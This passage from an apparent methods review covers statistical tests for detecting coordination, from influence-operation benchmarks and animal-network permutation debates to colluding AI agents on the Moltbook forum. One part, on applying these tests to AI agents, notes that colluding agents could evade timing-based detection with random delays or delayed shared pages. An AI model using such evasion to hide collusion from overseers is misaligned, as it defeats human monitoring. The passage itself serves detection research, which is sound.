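The search found a significantly dense group in 91% to 96% of layers, depending on the null model. It did so almost as often where it recovered nothing. Of the 81 cases rated impossible across the four null models, the search found a significantly dense group in 77 but beat a random set in only 19. An investigator who saw only the density test would have had a "significant" group to accuse in nearly every case.

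The 19 successes also show that the ratings are approximate. The boundaries assume that every pair shares at least one item. When many pairs are untested, there is less noise, so a group can be detectable below the calculated boundary.

The ratings of layers as easy, hard or impossible predict recovery fairly well. To identify accounts, the spectral method picks those that contribute most to the pattern corresponding to the largest eigenvalue. In easy layers, its median F1 was between 0.35 and 0.66, depending on the null model. In hard and impossible layers, the median was at most 0.04. For reposts of the same post under the uniform-account model, the median over all operations was 0.62. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues had tested 20 earlier methods on the same operations, and the best had a median F1 of 0.39.

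That comparison isn't quite fair, because the spectral method was given the number of the operation's accounts in each layer. The earlier benchmark also used the labels, by scoring whichever cluster best matched the operation. A real investigator would have neither the counts nor the labels. They also couldn't rate a new log, because calculating the signal requires knowing who is in the group. They could still use the formulas beforehand to work out what size of group would be detectable in the log at a given signal.

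The spectral method picked groups of mostly control accounts that were more synchronised than the known operation. In the pooled layers, most of which were easy, a median of 4% to 22% of the accounts it picked belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. The groups it picked had signals 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong as the operations'. So the search doesn't fail simply because the operations were too faint.

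Some of these groups may really have been coordinating. Seckin and colleagues warn that their controls could include coordinated accounts, such as those run by a cryptocurrency spammer, and that an evaluation would wrongly count detecting them as an error. Even if they were coordinating, the density test would have led an investigator to a different group from the one under suspicion.

Panayiotou and colleagues also found that the strength of a group's links is a poor indicator of who is in it. They measured a group's cohesion by how often its members reposted the same content within a window. For an operation attributed to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, the largest group found using one-minute windows consisted almost entirely of the operation's accounts, yet its cohesion was low because pairs rarely shared more than one repost per minute.

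#### Where the independence assumptions fail

The boundaries assume that the scores of different pairs are independent once the null model has accounted for ordinary behaviour. Timing scores can't be strictly independent, because if A acts within five seconds of B, and B within five seconds of C, then A acts within ten seconds of C. One very active or unusually regular account can also raise the scores of all its pairs at once.

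Shuffling the scores among the links breaks up these patterns. High scores that were tightly clustered in the real graph are scattered across the shuffled one, so the real graph looks denser. This probably explains much of why the density test is nearly always significant. The test shows that high scores cluster, which they may do whenever several accounts react to the same event.

Fisher's method also assumes that the gaps within a pair are independent. If two agents read ten pages in the same order during one session, the ten gaps are close to a single observation, but the method counts them as ten, so the p-value can be far too small.

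The model also assumes that every member of the group is equally synchronised with every other. But an operation may consist of several teams, or of a leader whom the others follow at different speeds. Averaging over all pairs can therefore hide a small, tightly synchronised team within a large, loosely connected operation.

#### From influence operations to AI agents

All of these measurements come from human-run influence operations, although some of the accounts may have been automated. The studies did not test whether the percentages or F1 scores apply to AI agents. The formulas are easier to apply to agents because they depend only on the numbers of agents and the distribution of the scores. However, they still require independence, which agents that share a scheduler or a model are likely to violate more severely than people do.

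A colluding group of agents may also leave no short gaps between their actions. If one agent writes an answer on a shared page at nine and another reads it at noon, the three-hour gap will probably look ordinary under all four null models, even though the first agent has helped the second. Agents that do act together can add random delays. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) calls the timing of posts "trivially easy to change", and an agent can wait before its next action with one line of code.

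## Permutation tests on who messages whom

A logged message shows that one agent contacted another, which a shared page or a nine-second gap does not. But contact is often unremarkable, because developers build many systems for agents to message each other, and forums exist for replies. An investigator therefore has to find out whether two agents had more contact than their assigned workflow, roles and the posts they could see would produce.

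### Keeping the message totals

A null model for messages should at least preserve how many messages each agent sent and received, because these totals can be very unequal. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that the average agent on the Moltbook forum had replied to 11.7 others, but the median agent had replied to only one. A few "super-repliers" accounted for much of the difference. A null model that ignored how much each agent wrote would make many of the super-repliers' links look excessive.

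Casiraghi, Nanumyan and colleagues (2017), in *From Relational Data to Graphs*, describe a null model that keeps both totals on average. Suppose agent i sent sᵢ messages, agent j received rⱼ, and the log contains m messages. An urn holds sᵢrⱼ balls for each sender and recipient, or m² balls altogether. Drawing m balls gives one random log. The probability that i sends j exactly x messages is

P(X = x) = C(sᵢrⱼ, x) · C(m² − sᵢrⱼ, m − x) / C(m², m),

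and the expected number is sᵢrⱼ/m. No shuffling is needed.

Casiraghi and colleagues tested this method on records of which students and staff at MIT had been near each other. Of 2,952 links, 626 passed at a cutoff of 0.01, and these links accounted for 85.5% of recorded contacts. A clustering program found three groups in the unfiltered graph and six in the filtered one, and the six matched the real labs and classes better.

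Researchers have also tested phone calls against random pairing. *Statistically validated mobile communication networks* (2014) held each subscriber's call totals fixed and found that even some links with many calls failed the test. *Communication cliques in mobile phone calling networks* (2015) describes a Chinese network with 16.8 million directed links before testing, and *A comparative analysis of the statistical properties of large mobile phone calling* (2014) validated 2.5 million links in what appears to be the same network. The validated links probably include many between relatives or colleagues. People don't choose whom to call at random, so rejecting random pairing reveals little about why two of them talk.

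### Holding the workflow fixed

Agents in an assigned team don't choose their recipients at random either. Suppose 20 agents work in five teams, each with one orchestrator and three workers. The orchestrator sends each worker 20 tasks and gets 20 results back. Each worker also sends ten drafts to each of the other two workers on its team for checking. Each orchestrator therefore sends 60 messages and receives 60, each worker sends 40 and receives 40, and the log contains 900 messages.

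| Messages within a team | In the log | Expected from totals alone | Expected from totals and permitted channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to a worker | 20 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Worker to orchestrator | 20 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Worker to another worker | 10 | 1.8 | 10 |

If the null model keeps only the totals, the p-value for ten messages between two workers is about 0.00002. This is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 380 ordered pairs, and the links to and from orchestrators have even smaller p-values. The validated graph consists of five cliques of four agents each, which could look like five colluding groups. If the null model also allows messages only within teams, the expected counts match the log exactly and no link is significant.

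Casiraghi and colleagues include such knowledge by giving each ordered pair a propensity, which makes its balls more or less likely to be drawn. A pair with a propensity of zero cannot interact. They tested this on reported encounters between members of a karate club that had two classes. When they gave pairs in the same class higher propensities, only 8 of the 78 observed links remained significant. As with restrictions on which pages agents can open, this adjustment is safe only if the members did not choose their own classes.

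Fixing the totals can also hide collusion. Suppose two workers in one team send each other 25 messages each way instead of 10. Their totals rise from 40 to 55, and the null model holds these higher totals fixed. Because each worker has so few other permitted recipients, the expected count under the null model rises to about 20 messages in each direction. The p-value for 25 is roughly 0.04, which is far from significant after a correction for the 60 permitted channels.

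The other four teams provide a better baseline because they do the same work. They average ten messages per channel between workers. If these counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten, the probability of 25 or more is about 0.00005. However, the investigator then has to rule out that this team had harder drafts to check.

On a forum, the workflow is mostly the feed, which determines the posts each agent sees. Suppose an agent replied to ten posts, choosing each from 20 visible posts, three of which were by a second agent. If it chose at random, it would reply to the second agent 10 × 3/20 = 1.5 times on average. Calculating this average for a real log requires a record of what each agent was shown. Mukherjee and colleagues' snapshots of Moltbook's feeds are too infrequent to provide that record.

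*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* used a null model that did not account for the feed, rewiring a graph of 161,320 reply links while keeping the number of agents that each agent replied to and received replies from. The real graph had more clustering than the rewired ones and split more clearly into communities. Yet in a random sample of 5,000 agents, nearly all patterns of three connected agents were rarer than in the rewired graphs, which is hard to reconcile with the higher clustering. According to the paper, the platform's design may explain some of its results. Agents that see the same threads will reply to the same authors, and rewiring removes this effect along with any real preference for particular partners.

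### Why links that share an agent are not independent

The investigator may also want to know whether the message graph matches another pattern among the agents, such as which pairs give the same wrong answers on a test. An ordinary correlation or regression would treat every pair as a separate observation. But an agent that is talkative, or whose messages were logged more completely than the others', raises the counts for all its pairs. *Sensitivity of MRQAP Tests to Collinearity and Autocorrelation Conditions* (Dekker, Krackhardt and Snijders, 2007) reports that in Krackhardt's 1988 simulations, this kind of dependence could easily push the false-positive rate of ordinary regression above 50%.

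Suppose six agents take a test. Three of them message each other and give identical wrong answers, and no other pair exchanges messages or gives identical wrong answers. If an investigator shuffles the message counts freely among the 15 pairs of agents, the three messaging pairs coincide with the three pairs with identical wrong answers in one shuffle out of 455, so the p-value is about 0.002.

This greatly overstates the evidence. If A's answers match B's and B's match C's, then A's must match C's, so the third match adds no information. Most of the free shuffles also spread the three message links over four or more agents, although the real links join only three. The correct test compares the real group with all 20 possible groups of three agents, which gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05.

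### The Mantel test and the quadratic assignment procedure

Mantel developed a test for this kind of data in 1967, to study whether cases of a disease cluster in space and time. Hubert and Schultz generalised it in 1976 as the quadratic assignment procedure (QAP), and Krackhardt's papers of 1987 and 1988 helped establish it in social network research.

1. Write the messages and the matching answers as two square tables, with the agents in the same order along the rows and columns of both. Calculate the correlation between the tables, leaving out the diagonal.
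2. Shuffle the agents' names in one table. Each agent's row and column must move together.
3. Calculate the correlation again.
4. Repeat this many times, and calculate the p-value from the number of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one.

Applying the same shuffle to the rows and columns keeps the structure of the message graph intact. An agent that wrote to everyone still does so in the shuffled table, but under another name. Six agents have only 720 possible orders, and 36 of them leave the same three agents in the trio's positions, which gives the p-value of 0.05.

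The quadratic assignment procedure (QAP) tests whether two tables are unrelated. It can't show whether agents message each other more than their workflow requires, because shuffling only reassigns the agents' labels, so every shuffled table contains cliques of the same sizes as the real one.

Krackhardt (1992), in *A Caveat on the Use of the Quadratic Assignment Procedure*, objected to using QAP to check whether a model fits a network. Krackhardt simulated data from a known model with a little noise, then used QAP to test whether that model fitted. A valid test at the 5% level should reject the true model 5% of the time. With ten nodes, QAP rejected one kind of model in 99.9% of 1,000 samples and another kind in none. QAP shuffles the names, which does not simulate how data scatter around a model, so its p-values had no useful meaning as a test of fit.

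#### Controlling for a third table

Teammates may both message each other and give similar answers because they work on the same task. The investigator can add a third table that records which agents are in the same team:

Y = βX + γZ + E,

where Y contains the matching answers, X the messages, Z the teams and E the remaining variation. The question is whether β differs from zero.

The obvious approach, shuffling the names in Y, tests whether messages and teams *together* are unrelated to the answers. Dekker and colleagues suspect that many researchers used this version without realizing it, because for years the main software package for network analysis offered no other. Shuffling X instead breaks the real connection between messages and teams.

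Dekker and colleagues proposed double semi-partialing, which removes the part of X that Z can predict, shuffles the rows and columns of what is left, and fits the regression with Z still included. In their simulations, this and an older residual method were the most reliable of five versions. All five were less reliable when the data were extremely skewed and Z had a strong influence. Message tables can easily have both problems, since most pairs of agents may exchange no messages and the workflow determines much of the remaining traffic.

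### The dispute over animal networks

Biologists who study animal societies have used permutation tests for decades and have recently argued about what the results mean. Many of their graphs show co-occurrence, linking two animals if observers saw them in the same group.

Bejder and colleagues introduced the usual method of shuffling such records in 1998. They wrote the data as a table of groups and animals. If animal A was in group 1 but not group 2, and animal B was in group 2 but not group 1, the method can swap the two animals. As with the shuffles of agent-item tables, the swaps preserve the row and column totals, which here are the size of each group and the number of times observers saw each animal. The null hypothesis is that, within these limits, animals associate at random.

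Farine (2017), in *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis*, recommended shuffling the raw records because this could account for biases in how people observe animals. Many researchers combined such shuffles with regression to test whether a trait such as age or sex was related to an animal's social position.

#### Shuffling the records

Weiss, Franks and colleagues (2020), in *Common datastream permutations of animal social network data are not appropriate*, showed that this combination often gives false positives. They simulated animals with real social preferences, gave each animal a random trait unrelated to those preferences, and tested for a relationship. They ran each of two scenarios 200 times, with 10,000 shuffled datasets per run.

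In the first scenario, 20 to 100 animals associated in pairs, and the test was whether animals with similar traits had stronger links. Shuffling the records gave a false positive in 41% of runs, while shuffling the animals' names gave one in 6%. In the second, the animals gathered in groups, and the test was whether the trait predicted the total strength of an animal's links. Shuffling records gave a false positive in 43.5% of runs, and shuffling names in 7%. Using a t-value instead of the regression coefficient reduced the false positive rate from shuffling records only to 21% in the first scenario and 28% in the second.

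Shuffling the records removes the animals' preferences, so their links become more alike. A chance relationship between a trait and the observed links then looks large by comparison, because the links in the shuffled networks vary little with any trait. More observations made the problem worse.

Weiss and colleagues stress that the shuffle itself was sound. It showed that the animals did not associate at random, but the researcher wanted to know whether the trait mattered. An investigator can easily make the same mistake with agents. If the investigator redraws the recipients of all messages and then finds that agents with the same owner are unusually close, the result may only show that the agents have regular partners.

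Shuffling names had low error rates partly because the study assigned each animal its trait independently, which makes the names interchangeable.

#### Shuffling the names

Hart, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Common permutation methods in animal social network analysis do not control*, tested what happens when names are not interchangeable. They simulated networks of 20 animals with no real effect and ran each test 1,000 times. The links and the variable being tested both depended on the individual animals in one set of simulations, and on overlapping cliques of four in another.

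| Method | False positives when links depend on individuals | False positives when links depend on cliques |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 37.0% | 65.9% |
| QAP | 6.4% | 19.5% |
| Regression with a term for each animal | 0.6% | 5.4% |

QAP works when the dependence comes from individuals, because moving a row and its matching column together preserves everything that depends on one individual. But it breaks the alignment between cliques in the two tables, so shared clique membership looks like a direct relationship. This is a serious concern for agents, which often work in teams.

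The last method adds two unknown numbers to the prediction for each pair, one for each member. It also found more of the real effects than QAP did (72.5% against 62.5% in the clique simulations), but Hart and colleagues say that nobody knows how common these kinds of dependence are in real data. They also defend Bejder and colleagues' original test, because records are interchangeable if animals associate at random.

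#### A proposed repair

In *Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data*, Farine and Carter (2021) accept the criticism of shuffling records but point out that shuffling names fails when the observed network is biased. They propose a "double permutation" that uses both. The researcher first shuffles the records within each place and period, then subtracts the median value across the shuffles from the real value for each animal or link. The researcher then tests these deviation scores by shuffling names.

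The methods were compared in three sets of simulations. The first two tested how well connected an animal was. In the first, 5 to 120 animals gathered in groups, and in one version animals with a certain trait preferred crowded places without being more sociable. In the second, observers followed one animal at a time and missed 20% of the females present. The third set tested whether relatives had stronger links, in a network where other preferences mattered but kinship did not.

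| False positives | No effect or bias | Preference for crowded places | Missed females | Kinship irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling names | 4.8% | 88.4% | 60.4% | 5.1% |
| Shuffling records | 26.0% | 23.9% | 34.2% | 18.6% |
| Double permutation | 4.7% | 10.8% | 7.0% | 5.2% |

The repair does much better overall, but it still gives twice the intended error rate when animals prefer crowded places. It is also unreliable for betweenness, which measures how often an individual lies on the shortest path between two others. An investigator might use betweenness to look for an agent that relays messages between groups. When animals preferred crowded places, 67.0% of the betweenness results were false positives. In the second set, the repair missed 86.2% of real differences even when observers saw every animal.

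The missed females in that simulation are similar to agents on a server that loses part of its log. Adding the number of observations to the regression and then shuffling names raised the false-positive rate from 60.4% to 68.2%, so an obvious correction for incomplete logging can make a test worse.

#### Modelling the contacts directly

*Five misunderstandings in animal social network analysis*, by Redhead, Kawam, Weiss, Hart and colleagues, proposes largely replacing permutation tests with models of how the data arose. In one example, the number of contacts from a to b follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ·S, where λ is the true rate and S is the time spent observing the pair, so the model accounts for uneven observation.

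Such a model still depends on correct assumptions about causes. Redhead and colleagues show that contacts from a to b can correlate with contacts from b to a for several reasons. The two may reciprocate, observers may have watched some pairs longer, or a trait such as age may affect contacts in both directions. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Choosing a shuffle for agents

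A permutation test can reject only the null hypothesis that its shuffle implements, so the investigator should decide which agents or messages would be interchangeable if nobody had colluded. Orchestrators and workers are not interchangeable, and neither are workers on different tasks. Farine and Carter suggest restricting swaps to comparable individuals, but warn that the groups quickly become small. For example, splitting 40 animals by two yes-or-no characteristics leaves an average of ten per group.

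Each of the five teams allows even fewer distinct shuffles. Suppose two workers in one team exchange the most messages and also give the same wrong answers. If the investigator shuffles names only among that team's three workers, the busiest pair is also the pair with matching errors in a third of the shuffles, so the p-value can't be below 1/3. If the same pattern appears in all five teams, the p-value falls to (1/3)⁵, or about 0.004. A test that accounts for the workflow may therefore need many similar teams to detect anything.

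Farine and Carter also recommend checking a test by giving individuals random traits and counting how often the test finds a relationship. For agents, the investigator should give some of these traits to whole teams. If each agent gets its trait independently, a test that shuffles names will pass the check even when it would fail on traits that teammates share.

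## How shared infrastructure produces links without coordination

Two agents that have no contact can still act at the same times if something else drives them both. To work out how much overlap this creates, divide the log into T time windows, and let p₁(t) and p₂(t) be the probabilities that the two agents act in window t. Suppose that, given these probabilities, neither agent's actions depend on the other's. The expected number of windows in which both act is then

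Σ p₁(t) · p₂(t) = T · (p̄₁ · p̄₂ + Cov(p₁, p₂)),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities over the whole log. The covariance is positive if the two probabilities tend to rise and fall together. A null model that spreads each agent's actions evenly over the log includes only the product of the averages. The covariance term then looks like unexplained overlap, and it grows in proportion to T, so a longer log makes an innocent pair look more suspicious.

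Suppose agents wake every four hours, and an investigator divides a week into 2,016 five-minute windows. Each agent wakes 42 times. If the wake-ups fell at random, two agents would share 42 × 42 / 2,016, or about 0.9, windows on average. But four hours contain 48 five-minute windows, so the agents can follow only 48 different schedules, or phases.

| Pair | T × product of averages | T × covariance | Shared windows |
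|---|---|---|---|
| Random wake-ups | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Same phase | 0.9 | 41.1 | 42 |
| Different phases | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

Among 1,000 agents with random phases, one pair in 48 has the same phase, which makes about 10,400 perfectly synchronised pairs. If wake-ups were random, the probability that a given pair matched perfectly would be about 10⁻⁸⁷, so these links would survive any correction for multiple testing. The average overlap across all pairs is still 0.9, exactly as chance predicts, so checking the average wouldn't reveal the synchronised pairs.

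Real phases are often far from random. Cron, the usual scheduler on Unix-like computers, runs a typical "every 20 minutes" job at 0, 20 and 40 minutes past the hour on every machine. If all 1,000 agents used such a job, all 499,500 pairs would be synchronised.

People's timetables raise the same difficulty. *Physical co-presence of workers is linked with the evolution of interfirm networks* (2026) compared how often workers from different firms were in the same place with how often they would have been if their movements had been shifted in time. Real encounters were typically 61% more likely, but the paper notes that this doesn't show whether anyone had planned to meet.

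### Schedulers

Many agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that periodically wakes an agent to work through a checklist, a cycle called the heartbeat. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives the interval on Moltbook as four hours or more. *Form Without Function*, which compared archived copies of the forum's instruction files, reports that the interval changed to 30 minutes on 5 February. A 30-minute heartbeat contains six five-minute windows, so if agents' timings were random, one in six pairs would wake in the same window every time.

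Li used the heartbeat to try to distinguish agents that ran on their own from agents that a person had prompted. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the times between posts by their mean to get the coefficient of variation (CoV). Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced.

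A high CoV is poor evidence that a person was involved. If an agent wakes on a perfect schedule and posts at each wake-up with probability q, its CoV is √(1 − q). This is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three quarters of its wake-ups.

Interruptions matter even more. A security breach in Moltbook's first week took it offline for 44 hours, according to Li. If an agent posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown, and its record had 60 intervals including the 44-hour gap, its CoV would be 1.1 and Li's thresholds would class it as human-influenced. Li describes dropping intervals shorter than one second but doesn't mention dropping the shutdown. The change of heartbeat has a similar effect. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and every 30 minutes for the next five would have a CoV of 1.24.

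Li's main validation has the same flaw. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li takes this as a sign that human-operated agents returned first. But any agent that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it has a very long gap between posts, which makes its timing look irregular. Owners also had to log their agents in again after the restart, even if the agents ran on a schedule. Li contradicts this interpretation elsewhere, attributing a burst of regular posting after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before people did.

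Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li's start and end times are 68 hours apart, but *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's account of how it found the breach, puts Wiz's first contact with the forum's maintainer four hours after Li's start time.

*Form Without Function* interprets irregular timing the opposite way. It classed 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents as irregular and concluded that they were automated, because many of them acted in bursts with less than a second between actions. It counted both comments and posts, whereas Li counted only posts. Neither study had agents known to be automated or human-operated on which to test its interpretation.

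For an interaction graph, whether two agents share a phase matters more than how regularly either one acts. Two agents that act at highly irregular times can still be perfectly synchronised if one script drives them both.

### Operators

Wiz examined Moltbook's exposed database and found 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Most of the agents were apparently inactive, since Li found only 55,932 that had posted or commented in the first two weeks. The average owner therefore probably had far fewer than 88 active agents, but many links in a graph of the forum could still join agents with the same owner.

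Li describes an extreme case in which four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in the initial dataset (32%), nearly all of them on 5 February. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts.

This may be right, but the short gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. Li proposes comparing them with the gaps that independent accounts would leave, but gives no figures for these. The four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to comment on a new post, so independent delays would usually produce gaps of several minutes. But two scripts that worked through the same list of new posts in the same order would not have independent delays, even if they belonged to different people. The accounts' comments were also more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which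 Li acknowledges is evidence against a single operator.

These accounts' posts seem more telling. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) ranks the forum's posts by score, and three of the four accounts wrote three of the top four. All three posts had titles about awakening or autonomy and scored between 585,000 and 731,000.

Zhang and colleagues also searched nine days of Moltbook data, covering 27,270 agents, for accounts under common control. They looked for duplicate posts or comments, activity in the same ten-minute windows, names that differed only by a number, and agents that replied to themselves. They found 160 pairs with a Jaccard index above 0.5, meaning that both agents were active in more than half of the windows in which either was. The top pair shared 61 of 64 windows.

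Zhang and colleagues don't report a chance baseline for these pairs. Independent agents with 62 active windows each, scattered at random over nine days, would share only about three, so random overlap doesn't explain the top pair, but a shared schedule could. An agent that acted at every four-hour wake-up would be active in 54 windows over nine days. If two agents wake in the same windows and each acts at a wake-up with probability q, independently of the other, their Jaccard index is about q / (2 − q). This exceeds 0.5 if q is above two thirds, and it reaches the top pair's value of 0.953 if q is about 98%. Shared schedules could account for all 160 pairs, and so could shared scripts or private messages.

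Similar names are better evidence of common ownership than duplicate posts are. Zhang and colleagues found 301 groups of agents with numbered variants of the same name, the largest with 141 members. They also found one text posted 2,411 times under 136 names, but it was a command for creating a cryptocurrency token, so unrelated owners who wanted the token might each have posted it.

Zhang and colleagues found that 3,734 agents showed at least one of the four signals, and they conclude that nearly one agent in seven was part of a coordinated campaign. That conclusion is too strong, because the total includes agents that did nothing more suspicious than reply to their own posts, which 1,183 agents did. Mukherjee and colleagues are more cautious about their own Moltbook data and recommend treating detected coordination as a risk signal, not as proof of intent.

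### Base models

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, including the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

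This has the same form as the formula for shared time windows, with questions in place of windows. The last term is the covariance of the errors.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. They measured errors in the models' answers and in probes, simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Suppose two agents each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They would both be wrong on about 4 questions if their errors were independent, about 8 if the correlation were 0.26, and about 10 if it were 0.36. Most of the excess over 4 therefore remains even if the agents run on models from different families.

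When models get the same question wrong, they also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If the 100 questions had four options each, errors were independent and every wrong option was equally likely, the two agents would give the same wrong answer to only one or two questions. With about 10 shared errors and 87% agreement, they would give the same wrong answer to eight or nine. An investigator who treated identical wrong answers as a sign of copying would therefore see strong evidence of it between two agents that had never communicated.

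*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so errors may become more correlated as models improve. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the paper identified no public connection between them. An investigator who relies on model names may therefore miss a shared origin.

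*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a better baseline than one that assumes all wrong options are equally attractive. Models can favour certain positions in a list, so the paper's null model shuffles the answers while preserving how often each model chose each wrong option. But if a question has one very tempting wrong answer, agents that answered separately would still agree on it more often than this null model predicts. To allow for that, the investigator needs to know how often isolated copies of the models choose the same wrong answer to the same question.

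### Prompts, feeds and queues

A change to the instruction files that Moltbook's agents download affects thousands of agents at once. *Form Without Function* identified six such changes. After one limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After another told agents not to post just because some time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. These are before-and-after comparisons on a fast-changing forum, so other events may have contributed. In a log, such a change can look as if thousands of agents had agreed to alter their behaviour on the same day.

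Even an example in an instruction file can create a hub item. Every posting example in the archived instruction files used the sub-forum "general", which received 63% of all posts. These examples probably help explain the "town square" that produced nearly 32 million links in Price and colleagues' co-participation graph.

The files also shape what agents write. References to "my human" appeared in 17.2% of content before the shutdown, and Li traces the phrase to a file that suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today". Text similarity would link these agents even if none had read another's posts.

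A feed adds overlap by showing many agents the same items. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents occurred on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and attributes these contacts to agents finding new posts in their feeds. Suppose agents wake every four hours, and each comments on two of the 20 newest posts, chosen at random. Two agents that wake at the same time would both comment on an average of 2 × 2 / 20 = 0.2 posts per wake-up, or 8.4 a week. If they chose from 2,000 posts, the average would be 0.08 a week. Agents that wake at different times may have no posts in common, because newer posts have replaced the earlier ones in the feed.

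A task queue can produce overlap in the same way. If 20 tasks about one company arrive together, the agents that receive them will probably open the same pages within minutes of each other. A queue can also push overlap below the level expected by chance. If it gives each task to only one agent, the agents will share no tasks, which would be unlikely under a shuffle that ignores the queue. An investigator could mistake this separation for an agreed division of labour.

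### Rate limits and outages

When a service fails or refuses further requests, the agents that depend on it stop together and often resume together. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that shared a checklist and were scheduled to visit Moltbook every 20 minutes. The researchers restarted sessions by hand when rate limits or a shortage of server resources disrupted them, and sometimes changed the visit frequency to reach the intended number of sessions. The session times therefore partly reflect when the researchers intervened.

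A shared pause, like a gap in the log, squeezes independent activity into less time, which raises the overlap expected by chance. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they test whether two neurons fire together. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* (Agmon, 2012) gives an example in which a shared input silences two neurons for a fifth of a recording, raising the expected number of chance coincidences from 400 to 500.

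### Shuffling among similar agents

The most direct remedy is to shuffle only among agents with the same model, operator and schedule. In the four-hour example, the investigator would exchange page visits only between agents with the same phase. Two such agents would then share 42 wake-ups in every shuffled log, as they do in the real one, so waking together would no longer count as evidence of coordination.

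However, the groups soon become too small, a problem Farine and Carter warn about with restricted swaps between animals. With 1,000 agents and 48 phases, each phase has about 21 agents. Dividing the phases further by four models and ten operators would give 1,920 possible groups, about two for every agent, so many agents would have nobody to exchange visits with. Merging similar groups would make more shuffles possible but would reintroduce some of the covariance. The investigator also needs to know each agent's model, operator and schedule, which may not be possible when studying a public forum.

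### Jitter tests

An investigator can use a jitter test without knowing what causes a shared rhythm, as long as the rhythm is slow. In *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling*, Amarasingham, Harrison and colleagues (2011) simulated two neurons that fired independently but whose firing rates followed the same random changes. The neurons fired within a millisecond of each other 575 times, compared with about 500 expected at constant rates, and a test that simply shuffled the trials rejected independence.

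The jitter test divides the recording into short intervals and moves each spike (a neuron firing) to a random point within its own interval. Amarasingham and colleagues used intervals of 20 milliseconds and made 10,000 jittered copies. Every copy has the same number of spikes in each interval as the real recording, so it preserves any rhythm much slower than 20 milliseconds.

For agents, the intervals might be ten minutes long. The jittered logs would preserve working hours, long outages and an afternoon-long rush to a page. Jittering is stricter than the account-activity model of Iannucci and colleagues, which doesn't allow for such rushes.

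Agmon warns that moving events too far removes chance coincidences that a shared rhythm caused, so the test overstates synchrony. If events move less than the gap that counts as synchronous, nearly all the coincidences survive, and the test can't distinguish real synchrony from chance.

With scheduled agents, there may be no suitable length for the random time shifts. Suppose A and B wake up at the same second 42 times, and the investigator shifts each of B's actions by up to a minute in either direction. On average, only 3.5 of the 42 will remain within five seconds of A's, so the 42 observed matches will look like strong evidence of coordination. The test keeps slow shared rhythms from being mistaken for coordination, but a scheduler can align actions as precisely as a deliberate plan can.

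### When influence and similarity can't be separated

Suppose the investigator suspects that B influences A but doesn't know everything the two agents share. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that it may then be impossible to tell influence from hidden similarity, however much data the investigator collects. Their argument concerns people, but it applies to agents whose operators give them hidden instructions that affect both whom they contact and what they do:

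1. What B did yesterday is evidence about B's instructions.
2. Since similar instructions make agents more likely to link, the link between A and B makes B's instructions evidence about A's.
3. A's instructions affect what A does today.

B's behaviour yesterday therefore predicts A's behaviour today, even if B has no influence on A. Controlling for A's own past doesn't solve this, because past behaviour reveals the instructions only imperfectly. The problem remains even if all the relationships are linear.

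Agent B's behaviour can predict agent A's much better than A's predicts B's even when B does not influence A. Shalizi and Thomas found such asymmetries in a simulated network without any influence. Among agents, a scheduler can easily create one by always starting B five minutes before A, which makes B seem to lead.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes similarity that leads people to form ties from environmental confounding, in which people with ties are exposed to the same outside influences. A scheduler, feed or outage shared by agents is an outside influence of this kind. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls* (Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) shows that an unmeasured shared context likewise prevents the usual adjustments from isolating influence.

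Shalizi and Thomas say an investigator can get around this problem by measuring either the part of the hidden trait that affects behaviour or the part that affects who links to whom. This is very hard with people but should be easier with agents, because much of what agents share is in prompts, model versions and configuration files that an operator can record.

Their paper also suggests a test that ignores the links. The researcher repeatedly splits the population into random halves and checks whether one half's past predicts the other half's future. This can reveal influence when the only other explanation is hidden similarity, although it may need a lot of data. It would not work for agents on a common clock, since each half's activity would predict the other's even without influence.

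### Negative controls

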